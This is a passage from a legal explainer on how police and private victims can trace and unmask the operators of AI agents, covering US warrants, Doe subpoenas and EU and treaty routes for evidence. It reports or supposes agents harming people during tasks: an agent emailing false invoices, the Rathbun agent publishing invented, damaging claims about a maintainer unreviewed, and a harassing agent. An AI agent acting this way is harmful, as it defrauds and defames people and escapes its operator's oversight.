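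The definition of electronic storage covers temporary copies that a service makes while transmitting a message, and copies it keeps as a backup. A log that a model provider keeps for its own safety team is arguably neither. If a court decided that such a log fell outside both halves of the Act, no statute would require a warrant for Paul's prompts. Prosecutors could try to get them with an ordinary subpoena, and Paul would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment.

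As long as providers demand warrants anyway and the government obtains them, no court has to settle these questions. Pell and Salgado's draft reform would make the answer clearer by defining "processing services" to match modern systems. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the present definitions also help determine the scope of the CLOUD Act, which deals with data in other countries.

### The 2025 warrant to OpenAI

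The first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data came from a child abuse investigation. Since 2019, Homeland Security Investigations had been trying to identify someone who ran hidden forums for sharing images of child sexual abuse. heise's *Precedent*, which draws on reporting by Forbes, reports 15 or more forums with at least 300,000 users. The forums ran on Tor, which hides users' IP addresses, so investigators had a username but no address to trace.

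The administrator told an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, and he shared some of his prompts and the replies. Two of the prompts were unrelated to the crime. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. The other involved a long poem, and he pasted in part of the result, verses in the style of Donald Trump about his love for the song "Y.M.C.A."

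In September 2025, federal authorities in Maine obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on the ChatGPT user. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant specified him by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, which he had entered on about 18 April 2025, and by ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI had to hand over information from April 2025 that could identify him, including names, login credentials, IP addresses and session records. heise adds that the warrant also covered his other conversations with ChatGPT and the account's payment data. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public.

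Investigators identified the suspect from what he told the undercover agent, not from the data. He had said that he was having medical examinations, had lived in Germany for seven years and had a father who had served in Afghanistan. These details led investigators to a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, and had applied for a job at the Pentagon. They charged him with conspiracy. The case is good evidence that investigators can get a warrant based on a prompt, and that OpenAI will respond to one. It does not show whether the spreadsheet would have identified him if he had talked less about himself.

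It also suggests that OpenAI can search for text across accounts. The company may be unable to find an account from a name or IP address alone, but it can apparently find one from a distinctive enough conversation. Pfefferkorn points out that a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably also list every account used to enter that prompt.

The replies were as useful as the prompts, because a model rarely gives the same long answer twice, even when two people ask the same question about Sherlock Holmes. If an agent posts its model's replies unaltered, its victims have the same kind of evidence, and a few of the longer messages from Paul's agent might identify his account just as precisely.

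### Known accounts and reverse warrants

For most warrants to technology companies, investigators already have a suspect. When the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, for example, it had already identified the person, so it could tell the company which account it wanted.

With a reverse warrant, investigators start from an event or a piece of text and ask the provider which accounts match it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes two main forms. Investigators use geofence warrants, like the one in *Chatrie*, to find phones that were near a place at a certain time, and keyword warrants to find people who searched for a particular term, such as the address of a house that later burned down.

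Police quickly came to rely on geofence warrants. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021, they made up over a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants.

Lawyers disagree about whether the OpenAI warrant was a reverse warrant or a targeted one. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a probable reverse warrant because investigators did not know the account. Suarez and Mieczkowski call it targeted because investigators were looking for a particular suspect. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn calls it the first known "reverse prompt warrant" but thinks it was properly narrow. The affidavit gave reasons to suspect the person who had entered the prompt,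 and a false match was very unlikely because the warrant relied on one prompt and two long replies. She contrasts this with a demand for everyone who searched for a street address, which might include an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier.

The main objection to reverse warrants is that they let the police search many people without reason to suspect any of them. To answer a geofence warrant, Google had to look through the records of everyone who used Location History, about 592 million people in 2018. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended authority the Fourth Amendment prohibits. Chatrie's lawyers made the same argument about the first step of his warrant.

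The government replies that probable cause concerns the place to be searched. In *Chatrie*, it argued that the police had good reason to believe Google's database held information that would help solve the robbery, and that they had asked for specific data from it. This argument is serious because courts have long allowed police to search the premises of people they do not suspect if there is cause to believe the evidence is there. The police had also limited the search to a small area and one hour.

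The way the officers chose whom to identify is harder to defend. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held the later steps unconstitutional because the warrant contained no criteria for narrowing the list. The officers first asked for further data and account information on all 19 users, and reduced their request only because Google insisted. For three of the nine users they settled on, the data showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Returning to a judge before identifying anyone would partly remedy the problem. The Congressional Research Service cites a Minnesota detective who obtained a second warrant before Google revealed any names.

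Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, goes further and proposes a new section of the Act that would ban reverse searches by default and permit only the categories Congress specifically approved, starting with geofence warrants. Investigators would have to show that the search was necessary and the crime serious, and the section would cap how many people the provider could identify. A reverse warrant for prompts would be illegal until Congress approved that category.

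Searches of chat logs also raise a free speech issue. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), a case about a keyword warrant, the Colorado Supreme Court held that judges must examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude" because search histories involve expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski think this applies more strongly to prompts, in which people often write out their reasoning in full.

These arguments apply to canaries, the signals that Chocron and colleagues propose planting where an agent will read them. Police who compel a provider to find the session that received a canary are using a reverse search. If the canary is a random code that only the suspected agent could have read, a search limited to a few minutes should match one session or none, which makes a strong case for particularity. The case is weaker for semantic canaries, because even a strict search of a large log could match some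 200 innocent sessions, and the police would have no specific reason to suspect any of those customers.

The request would be easier to defend because the provider goes through the logs itself and reveals only the matches. The majority in *Chatrie* found that a search occurred when the police acquired the data, which suggests that customers whose logs do not match may have little ground to object. Gorsuch thought the government had already conducted a search when it compelled Google to go through Chatrie's data. The Fourth Circuit may have to address this difference when it considers the first step of the warrant.

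A provider does not need a warrant to search its own logs and suspend the account after a platform complains, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. But a private company that acts as the government's instrument is subject to the same limits as the government, so if police design the canary and ask the provider to look for it, they would be wise to get a warrant before the search. It is uncertain what that warrant must contain. According to NC Criminal Law, it remains unclear even after *Chatrie* whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant.

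### A fraud case, record by record

Suppose an agent emails false invoices to small businesses, and a bakery in Ohio pays $8,400. The bakery reports the fraud to the FBI, which has the email and the number of the bank account that received the money. The operator, so far unknown, rents a server from a cloud host and uses a commercial model through an API. Investigators would probably request the records in roughly this order.

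| Step | Who holds the record | Instrument | What investigators may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank that received the $8,400 | Grand jury subpoena | The account holder's verified name and where the money went next |
| 2 | The email service | Subpoena under § 2703(c)(2) | An unchecked name, perhaps a phone number, and login addresses that belong to a cloud host |
| 3 | The cloud host | Subpoena under § 2703(c)(2) | Which customer had that address at that time, the card that paid for the server, and the customer's own login addresses |
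| 4 | The bank that issued the card | Grand jury subpoena | The cardholder's verified name |
| 5 | The email service and the cloud host | Court order under § 2703(d) | Whom else the account wrote to, and any records of the server's connections to a model provider |
| 6 | The cloud host | Warrant | The server's disk, with the agent's instructions, a list of targets and the API key |
| 7 | The model provider | Subpoena for the account behind the key, then a warrant for content | A second set of payment and login details, then the prompts and replies |

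The Stored Communications Act does not cover banks. Two years after *Miller*, Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which requires federal agencies to use formal legal process to get a customer's bank records and usually to notify the customer. That act largely exempts grand jury subpoenas, which is one reason prosecutors use them.

The first four steps do not require a judge's approval and may already produce two verified names, though those names may not belong to the operator. People who run invoice frauds often have the money sent to someone who forwards it for a fee, so the holder of the receiving account may know very little. The cardholder who paid for the server is a better lead, unless the card was stolen.

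The order at step 5 can reveal other victims, because the addresses on an email are not content. Those victims help establish probable cause for the warrants that follow, which are mainly useful for proving what happened. The instructions on the disk could show whether the operator told the agent to invent debts or the agent went wrong while doing a legitimate billing task. The model provider's log could confirm this and would be harder for the operator to alter.

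If the operator paid the host with a gift card and always logged in through a relay, the investigators might reach step 6 without a useful name. They could then use the API key to trace an account that the operator was less careful with. Since the key identifies that account, they can send the model provider an ordinary demand about a known customer. If the account belongs to a reseller, they subpoena the reseller too.

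The case is hardest if the operator deletes the server before the police arrive and leaves no backup. Investigators would then have no key, so they would need a reverse warrant requiring a model provider to identify the account that generated the invoice. They would have to guess which provider to approach, and if the operator ran the model himself, no provider would have a log to search. But they would know the bakery's name, the exact amount and the minute the email was sent. If the text is still in a provider's logs, those details would probably match a single account.

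## How private victims can learn an operator's name

The FBI may not have time to investigate an $8,400 loss like the bakery's, and defamation is not a crime in much of the United States, so a private victim who wants an operator's name usually has to sue. Since the victim doesn't know whom to sue, the complaint calls the defendant John Doe. The victim asks the court for permission to send a demand, called a Doe subpoena, to companies that hold identifying records.

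No civil case seeking to identify an agent's operator had come to light by early December 2026. The prominent defamation suits over AI text were brought against known defendants. The activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and Google over false statements he attributes to their AI systems. In July 2026 Google failed to get his case against it dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The law on unmasking anonymous defendants comes from cases about human scammers, pirates and critics, and courts would have to adapt it to agents.

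### Suing John Doe

Under federal rules, a plaintiff normally cannot demand evidence until the two sides have met to plan the case. A plaintiff cannot meet with an unknown defendant, so judges allow early discovery if the plaintiff shows good cause.

1. The victim files a complaint against John Doe, describing the harm and the legal claim.
2. The victim asks the judge for leave to subpoena the company closest to the harm, usually the platform.
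3. The company receives the subpoena and usually notifies the account holder, who has a few weeks to object.
4. If the records only point to another company, the victim goes back to the judge for leave to subpoena that one.
5. Once the victim has a name, it replaces "John Doe" in the complaint and the ordinary lawsuit begins.

*Kippes v. John Does 1-25* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is a typical fraud case. Someone calling herself Vicky Wang approached Patrick Kippes on LinkedIn and steered him to a fake cryptocurrency exchange, where he lost about $200,000. He hired a firm that traced the coins to accounts at five real exchanges. He then asked the court to let him subpoena those exchanges, the three messaging and social media companies Wang had used, and the two phone companies behind her numbers.

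The judge applied a four-part test from a 1999 case, *Columbia Insurance v. Seescandy.com*. Kippes had to describe the defendant specifically enough to show that this was a real person who could be sued in federal court, and list the steps he had taken to find that person. He also had to show that his claim could survive a motion to dismiss and that the subpoenas were likely to produce a name. An agent is not a person who can be sued, so its victim should describe the defendant as whoever controls the account.

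The judge let Kippes ask all ten companies for each account holder's legal name, street address, phone number and email address, and ask the exchanges for account balances. The judge refused his requests for identity-check files, transaction records, device identifiers and access logs. Internet Cases, a blog by the Chicago lawyer Evan Brown, describes a similar 2023 order from Wisconsin, in which the judge thought that requests for transaction logs and Social Security numbers went far beyond identifying the defendant.

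That limit works well enough for a cryptocurrency exchange that has checked its customers' names. It works poorly for an agent's social media accounts, because Paul, the invented harasser, could have registered them under any name. The IP addresses in the platform's access logs would be its most useful records, but a standard order might leave them out. Dana's lawyer would need to explain to the judge why IP addresses count as identifying information in her case. The court in *Kippes* refused only "at this time", so a plaintiff can try again if the names turn out to be false.

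### Delay and cost

Kippes could subpoena ten companies at once because he already knew which ones the scammers had used. Dana can see only the social platform. Its records might lead her to a cloud host, the host's records to a payment processor, and the processor's records to a bank. She would then need four rounds of subpoenas. The order in *Kippes* required new permission for any subpoena it did not list.

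Kippes filed his complaint on 24 April 2025 and got leave to send subpoenas on 7 August, fifteen weeks later. He spent some of that time satisfying the judge that the case belonged in federal court. The companies then had at least fourteen days to object. If Dana's first round took four months and each later one took two, she would learn the cardholder's name after ten months. Many states allow only a year to sue for defamation, and many federal courts will not let a plaintiff replace "John Doe" with a real name after the deadline. A victim who first spends two months waiting for informal help from the platform may run out of time.

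Small losses are hardly worth pursuing this way. Federal courts generally hear a fraud claim under state law only if more than $75,000 is at stake, so the bakery would have to use a state court and then get its subpoenas recognised wherever the companies are. If each round took a lawyer ten hours at $350 an hour, three rounds would cost $10,500, more than the bakery lost.

Doe suits cost little for plaintiffs who file nearly the same one repeatedly. Van der Sar reports in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive* that the adult film producer Strike 3 Holdings files thousands a year. It starts with an IP address that shared one of its films, subpoenas the internet provider for the subscriber's name, and usually offers a settlement. Each suit takes one round of subpoenas, and the paperwork barely changes from one suit to the next.

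The subscriber may be the wrong person. In a 2020 hacking case summarised by Internet Cases, a New Jersey court acknowledged this but allowed the subpoena because the subscriber might help identify the hacker. A magistrate judge in the same district had refused Strike 3's requests in 2019, partly because of the risk of misidentification, but a district judge reversed that decision in 2020.

Courts usually require that the account holder be told about the subpoena. The Wisconsin order gave users fourteen days to object before the exchanges released anything. Kippes persuaded his judge to forbid notice temporarily because the scammers could have moved the coins. Dana has no coins to protect, so Paul would probably be notified. He could then wipe his own computer, but not the subpoenaed company's records, because these orders commonly require the company to preserve them.

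### Names but not prompts

The Stored Communications Act restricts providers less when they give names to private parties than when they give them to the police. Under § 2702, a provider may give non-content records to non-governmental persons without waiting for legal process, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, an annotated copy of the statute. Few companies would name a customer to a stranger without a subpoena, which makes disclosure mandatory.

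Content is much harder for Dana to get. The police can obtain Paul's prompts with a warrant, but the Act's ban on disclosing content has no exception for civil subpoenas. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court held that Facebook and MySpace could not release private messages in response to a civil subpoena. Colorado Lawyer uses the case as an analogy for AI providers. Didwania (2023) discusses later attempts by civil litigants and criminal defendants to get around the ban, and argues that Congress, not the courts, should make any new exceptions.

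The argument that protects Paul from the police also limits what Dana can learn. If Pfefferkorn is right that prompts and replies are content and that model providers fall under the Act, Dana can find out who held the account but not what Paul told the agent to do. The files on Paul's rented server, including the API key, are also content.

The bar may even stop a model provider from searching its logs for Dana. Telling her that a certain account had received the sentence "nobody likes you" from the provider's model would arguably disclose the content of a reply. Police could try to get this information with a reverse warrant, but a civil plaintiff can't. Canaries and text matching are therefore mainly useful to police and the provider's own abuse team.

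Her best source for the instructions is Paul. Once he is a named defendant, she can demand his prompts through ordinary discovery, and he can export them from his account or agree to let the provider release them. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) notes that courts already treat AI queries and outputs much like emails in civil cases. Paul might have deleted everything by then. A judge can punish him for destroying evidence after he learned of the suit, but that would help her much less than having the instructions.

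Posts that a user made public are an exception. According to Justia's *California Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court ruled in a case involving Facebook that a user who makes a post public has in effect consented to its disclosure, so the provider must produce it in response to a valid subpoena. This could help Dana if Paul's agent deleted its public insults before she saved them.

A pending case could weaken the bar further. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Act doesn't cover Meta and Snap, because they can access and use their customers' data for their own business. The state's supreme court agreed that September to review the decision, and the parties finished their written arguments in January 2025. The law firm GMSR's page on the case, *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, still listed no ruling in July 2026. If the decision stands, plaintiffs will surely try to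 use it against chatbot companies that train on consumers' conversations. It would help less against Paul's provider, because providers usually don't train on API data.

The order to produce ChatGPT logs in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit is little help to Dana, because OpenAI was a defendant in that case and the logs had no names attached. The court also rejected a proposal to have OpenAI run the searches and hand over the results (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

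### OpenAI's rules for civil requests

Under its current policy on civil requests, published in April 2026, OpenAI accepts subpoenas and orders from two courts, the Santa Clara Superior Court and the federal court for the Northern District of California. A plaintiff in another state must first take the request through a California court. OpenAI does not accept service by email or through customer support. Requests about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland must go to its Irish company.

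The request must specify the product, the records the plaintiff wants and the period they cover, and it must identify the account with something like an email address. If the social platform gave Dana the email address behind one of the six accounts, and Paul had used the same address to sign up for his model, OpenAI could probably find him. If he used a different email address for each service, she would do better to trace his payment to the cloud host. She also has to guess that the model was OpenAI's.

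OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything, where the law allows. It may also object if the plaintiff is in litigation with the user and hasn't first tried to get the data from them. Dana can't request records from an unidentified John Doe, so this objection should matter only after Dana has his name.

### The tests for unmasking a speaker

Free speech is seldom an obstacle for fraud victims, and the judge in *Kippes* did not discuss it. It can be an obstacle for defamation victims, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech and some plaintiffs sue only to identify a critic they want to fire or harass. Defamation isn't protected, but when the plaintiff asks for the name, the judge can't yet tell whether the post is defamatory.

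Most state courts that have had to decide whether to unmask an anonymous speaker borrow from two decisions. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court refused to order disclosure because the company had not shown that the posts harmed it. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councillor in Delaware wanted the name of a blog commenter who had called him paranoid. The state's supreme court also refused, finding that no reasonable reader would take the comments as statements of fact.

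MJ Rathbun's post about Scott Shambaugh is a useful test. The table assumes that he had sued for defamation before the operator spoke up.

| Requirement | *Dendrite* | *Cahill* | The Rathbun post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The plaintiff must try to tell the speaker about the request, including on the board that carried the post, and allow time to respond | Much the same | Easy to attempt on GitHub, though perhaps only the agent would read it |
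| Exact words | The plaintiff must identify each statement | No separate requirement, since the evidence has to cover this anyway | Easy, because the post was public |
| Evidence | The claim must survive a motion to dismiss, with some evidence for every element | The plaintiff needs enough evidence to survive summary judgment on every element within the plaintiff's control | Promising for the invented details, poor for the insults |
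| Balance | The judge weighs the right to anonymous speech against the strength of the case and the need for the name | No separate balancing | Depends partly on whether the post is the operator's speech |

The notice requirement assumes that a person reads the account's messages. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to respond without asking, so it might have answered a legal notice itself without any human seeing it. The same could happen to an email from GitHub if the agent ran its own mailbox. A sensible judge would therefore want notice sent by several routes.

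On the evidence, much of the post would not support a defamation claim. Calling Shambaugh insecure or prejudiced is probably opinion, and the councillor's case failed for the same reason. The invented details are a stronger basis for a claim if they were damaging as well as false. Shambaugh could prove the falsity and the damage from his own knowledge, and the post was clearly published.

Fault is hard to prove before the operator is identified. A private person suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant was at least careless about the truth. The Decoder reports that the operator claims neither to have ordered the post nor to have read it before publication, and Shambaugh could hardly prove what an unknown person did or failed to check. In *Cahill*, the court faced a similar difficulty and excused public figures from proving, before they learned the speaker's name, that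 the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The same reasoning ought to excuse a victim from proving how carefully an unknown operator supervised an agent. If courts required that proof first, an operator could defeat almost any request by not supervising the agent at all.

### Whose speech is it?

An operator who wants to stay anonymous can argue that the post is protected speech because he published it. People have a right to publish words they did not write, as newspapers do, and an author who uses software to draft a pamphlet doesn't lose his rights in it. Unmasking the operator also exposes everything else on the account. Rathbun's operator, for example, later posted a statement on the agent's blog that was apparently written by hand and was plainly a person's anonymous speech.

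An operator's claim to anonymity as a speaker may be weaker when an AI agent produced the words, because a right to speak normally belongs to someone who has something to say. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) describes AI output as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Barrett wondered whether a platform that leaves its moderation decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Neither case involved an operator's anonymity, so neither settles whether an operator can claim it for an agent's output.

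The more an operator relying on this right insists that the post was his message, the easier it becomes to hold him at fault for it. But if he says he never saw the post, he has little expression of his own to protect.

Courts will probably apply the usual unmasking tests anyway, because nobody knows at the start whether a human dictated the post, and Shambaugh did not rule that out. The tests do little harm to a victim who can prove that a statement in the post is false. They mostly stop people from unmasking an operator over insults and opinions, which seems right whether a person or an agent wrote the insult.

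### The copyright shortcut

Copyright owners can sometimes get an operator's name without filing a lawsuit. Section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets them ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena to a service provider. They submit a copy of the takedown notice they sent the provider, a draft subpoena, and a sworn statement that they want the name only to protect their copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk issues the subpoena without a judge's review.

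Dana could use this if Paul's agent had reposted a photograph she took, but not for insults, however false. Even with the photograph, it would reach only some of the companies she needs.

That limit comes from the Ninth Circuit's *In Re Subpoena Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC and Coxcom LLC* (2025). The owners of a film called *Fall* had obtained a subpoena for the names behind 29 IP addresses that appeared to be sharing it. The internet provider, Cox, notified the affected customers. One wrote to the court that he had never downloaded the film and had left his Wi-Fi without a password. Nobody else objected, and Cox named the other 28.

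The court held that the subpoena was invalid. A valid request needs a takedown notice that identifies material the provider can remove or block, and a company that only carries traffic has nothing to take down. Two other federal appeals courts had reached the same conclusion in 2003 and 2005. Cox had already given out the names of 28 customers by the time of the ruling, which came 28 months after the clerk issued the subpoena.

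A § 512(h) subpoena can therefore reach the social platform or blog host that stores the copied photograph, but not the internet provider that can identify the subscriber. Dana might quickly get a false name and a throwaway email address, but would then need a Doe suit to go further. The subpoena is also poorly suited to a model provider's private log, because removing an entry from the log would not take anything off the internet.

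If someone objects to the subpoena, a judge reviews it, and free speech questions arise again. In 2022 a federal court in California quashed a subpoena seeking the identity of the person behind @CallMeMoneyBags, a Twitter account that mocked the wealthy. Rimmer, a lawyer at Proskauer, describes the decision as touching on both the First Amendment and fair use. The digital rights group EFF (2026) made similar arguments in March for a critic whom Watch Tower, the Jehovah's Witnesses' publisher, wanted Google to identify. The critic had reproduced a whole pamphlet to criticise it.

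A fair use objection doesn't always defeat a subpoena. In July 2026 a New York federal judge let a subpoena stand against an anonymous website operator because the copyright owner had a concrete claim and needed the name to sue, according to Mealey's *New York Federal Judge Finds Fair Use Showing Too Weak* (2026). Objections also delay disclosure. In a dispute over 104 website addresses, the copyright owner obtained its subpoena to the registrar GoDaddy on 2 June 2025, and an anonymous site operator challenged it on 1 August. TorrentFreak's *Judge: GoDaddy Must Unmask Owners of 100+ "Copyright-Infringing" Domains* reported the ruling requiring GoDaddy to identify the owners that December, about six months after the clerk issued the subpoena.

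## Records held in another country

An operator can rent a server in one country, pay for it with a card from another and buy model calls from a company in a third. Police in the victim's country usually have no direct power over companies abroad, so they may need a different legal process to get each record. More than half of criminal investigations already involve a cross-border request for electronic evidence, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*.

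Access to records depends more on which governments can legally compel the company to comply than on where the server is. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, made clear that US orders cover data that a provider under US jurisdiction stores anywhere in the world. European Union production orders also apply wherever the data is stored.

### A chain through five countries

Suppose the agent that sent false invoices had cheated a bakery in Turin instead of one in Ohio. Its operator lives in Canada, rents a server from a German host, pays with a card from a Lithuanian payment firm, and buys model calls from an American provider that receives European legal demands at an office in Dublin. An Italian prosecutor takes the case.

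| Record | Who holds it | The prosecutor's route | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer who rented the server | German host | European Production Order | 10 days |
| The server's disk, with the API key | German host | European Production Order approved by a judge | 10 days, unless Germany objects |
| The cardholder's verified name | Lithuanian payment firm | European Investigation Order | Up to 120 days |
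| The name and login addresses on the model account | American provider, through Dublin | European Production Order, if the rules cover the API | 10 days |
| Prompts and replies | American provider | Mutual legal assistance, leading to a US warrant | 10 months on average |
| The subscriber behind the operator's home connection | Canadian internet provider | Mutual legal assistance | No fixed limit |

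If everyone met the deadlines, the prosecutor could have the cardholder's name about 130 days after the first order. The prompts, which could show whether the operator meant to defraud anyone, would probably take much longer to obtain.

### Mutual legal assistance

The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. The Italian authorities would send a request to the US Department of Justice. As CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* explains, American officials must then obtain legal process from a US court on the foreign investigators' behalf. To get prompts, they normally need a warrant. The provider gives the records to the American authorities, who pass them to Italy.

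The first US mutual legal assistance treaty, with Switzerland, took effect in 1977. These treaties cover bank records and house searches as well as provider data, and a local court can check the request before anyone hands over content. But each stage takes time, and the provider may delete the records before the request arrives. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, can use 24-hour contact points to ask each other to have data preserved for at least 60 days while they prepare the full request.

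### CLOUD Act agreements

The CLOUD Act also created a faster route for countries that sign an agreement with the United States. According to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026), their authorities can send an order directly to an American provider without a US court reviewing each request. The order must concern serious crime. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, lists two agreements, with the United Kingdom since 2022 and Australia since 2024.

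If the bakery had been in Leeds, British police could have used this route to get the operator's prompts. But two of the Act's conditions are hard to meet when nobody knows who the operator is. Foreign police can't intentionally target Americans or anyone in the United States, and they can't rule out that an unknown operator is in one of those groups. They also have to specify a person, account or other identifier. They can do that if they have found an API key, but the requirement seems to exclude searching everyone's logs for a piece of text.

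Neither Italy nor the EU has such an agreement. Another Lawfare report, from 2026, describes the EU and Canadian negotiations as stalled, although the European Commission still calls its own talks ongoing.

### The EU e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in every EU member state except Denmark to send a European Production Order directly to a provider in another of these countries. The order goes to the provider's designated office or legal representative in the EU. The provider has 10 days to answer, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a comparable threat through critical infrastructure. Fines can reach 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*.

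The text that the European Union (2023) adopted has looser rules for the records that identify someone than for the rest.

| Data | Who can approve the order | Offences | Notice to the provider's host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data, and IP addresses and times requested only to identify a user | A prosecutor or judge | Any crime | None |
| Other traffic data, and content | A judge | Crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and listed offences such as attacks on computer systems | Required, unless the crime and the user both appear to be in the issuing state |

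A prosecutor can also issue a European Preservation Order, which requires a provider to keep data for 60 days and can be extended to 90. Mutual assistance takes ten months on average, but once the prosecutor confirms that a request for the data has been sent, the provider must keep the data until it receives the request and can respond. The Italian prosecutor should therefore send a preservation order for the prompts as soon as the API key is found on the disk.

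The Regulation excludes financial services, so the prosecutor needs a European Investigation Order for the Lithuanian card records. This is a request to the Lithuanian authorities, who collect the evidence themselves.

It is less certain whether the Regulation covers a model provider's API. A service that processes users' data qualifies only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. A chatbot that saves conversations probably meets that test. An API that returns a reply and keeps a log for the provider's own safety team may not, and the provider could argue that the API only processes the data.

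The prosecutor also needs something to identify the account, and the Regulation gives a user name, login ID and account name as examples. An order whose sole purpose is to identify a user doesn't need an identifier, but it can request only IP addresses, ports and times. A search of stored prompts for a canary doesn't fit easily into either kind of order, though a prosecutor might argue that the canary, a random code, is a unique identifier.

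### Early practice

Under the new system, authorities can send orders only to offices in member states that have implemented the accompanying directive on providers' EU offices. By 24 July, only 11 of the 27 states had adopted implementing laws, according to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* reports that part of the Dutch legislation is not due until early 2027.

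Ireland has done so, and many large technology companies have their European base there. The Irish justice minister said in 2025 that more than 600 providers could choose Ireland for their office and might receive hundreds of thousands of production orders a year.

By late September, EU authorities had begun issuing requests, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), but Morgan, Guard and Rexin, in *Bird & Bird: e-Evidence Orders are coming* (2026), report only indicators that orders have started. They name Germany, Finland, Italy, Slovakia and Sweden among the states whose authorities can issue them. No published figures yet show how many orders providers have answered within the ten-day legal deadline.

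### The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would extend direct requests beyond the EU, but it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* listed four in November 2026, the latest from Costa Rica in April. Another 48 countries, including Italy, Canada and the United States, have signed but not ratified it.

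Once the treaty applied between Italy and Canada, an Italian prosecutor could ask a Canadian internet provider directly for the operator's name. If the provider did not answer within 30 days, Italy could ask the Canadian government to enforce the request. However, Canada could opt out of direct requests when it ratified the treaty. Direct requests cover only subscriber information, so the prosecutor would need another way to get prompts.

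### Private plaintiffs

Private plaintiffs cannot use these criminal routes. But a victim suing outside the United States can ask a US federal court, under 28 U.S.C. § 1782, to order evidence for use in the foreign case.

Internet Cases describes how three South Korean entertainment companies, including HYBE, sought records from Google through a US court in 2024. They had sued in South Korea over YouTube channels that accused their K-pop groups of plagiarism and of hiding poor singing. The federal court for the Northern District of California let them subpoena Google for the identities of the people running the channels. Google was within the court's district, and the companies had an interest in the Korean cases and wanted the evidence for them. Google had to notify the account holders, who then had 30 days to object.

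A Korean victim of an agent could try the same approach with an American model provider. It should work for names but not prompts, because the Stored Communications Act still bars providers from disclosing content in civil cases.

An American victim who needs records from Europe has a harder task. If Paul, the invented harasser, used an OpenAI model and lived in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, Dana would have to serve her papers on OpenAI's Irish company, under Irish law and any applicable cross-border rules, such as the Hague Service Convention. Whether she must do this depends on where Paul lives, which she may not know until she has the records.

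The Hague Service Convention governs only how papers are delivered, so it does not give an American subpoena any force in Ireland. Dana's court could instead send the Irish courts a letter of request, asking them to obtain the evidence. The Hague Evidence Convention provides a standard channel for such letters, but Ireland has long stayed outside it. Many members also refuse some or all requests for documents before trial, which is when a Doe plaintiff needs them.

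Dana might do better to hire an Irish lawyer and apply for a Norwich Pharmacal order. Courts in Ireland and England use these orders to require a company that was innocently involved in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. The applicant usually pays the company's costs as well as her own.

A criminal complaint may be cheaper for a European victim. In Italy and France, victims can join a criminal case as civil parties, so they may learn the operator's name if a prosecutor obtains it.

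### When a country will not help

Suppose the Canadian operator had bought his model calls from a company in China. Chinese law forbids companies there to give evidence to foreign authorities without government approval, and China is not a member of the Budapest Convention. The Italian prosecutor could still ask for mutual assistance but could do little if China refused or never replied.

The German host and the Lithuanian payment firm would still have their records. The prosecutor would lose the provider's copy of the prompts but might find the operator's instructions on the server's disk, and could still get his name from the card. The trace is much more likely to fail if the operator also chose a host and a payment method in countries that don't cooperate. If he lives in such a country, investigators may learn his name but be unable to question him.

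The EU has some leverage over foreign providers that want European customers, because they must have an office or representative in the EU to receive orders. But fines are harder to collect from a company with no European assets.

A newer United Nations cybercrime convention could eventually bring more countries into a common system. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe the convention as untested, and governments have not agreed how much civil society groups may participate in overseeing it. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, warns that negotiations on an additional protocol could give Russia a chance to promote its controls on information.

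### Faster orders and weaker local review

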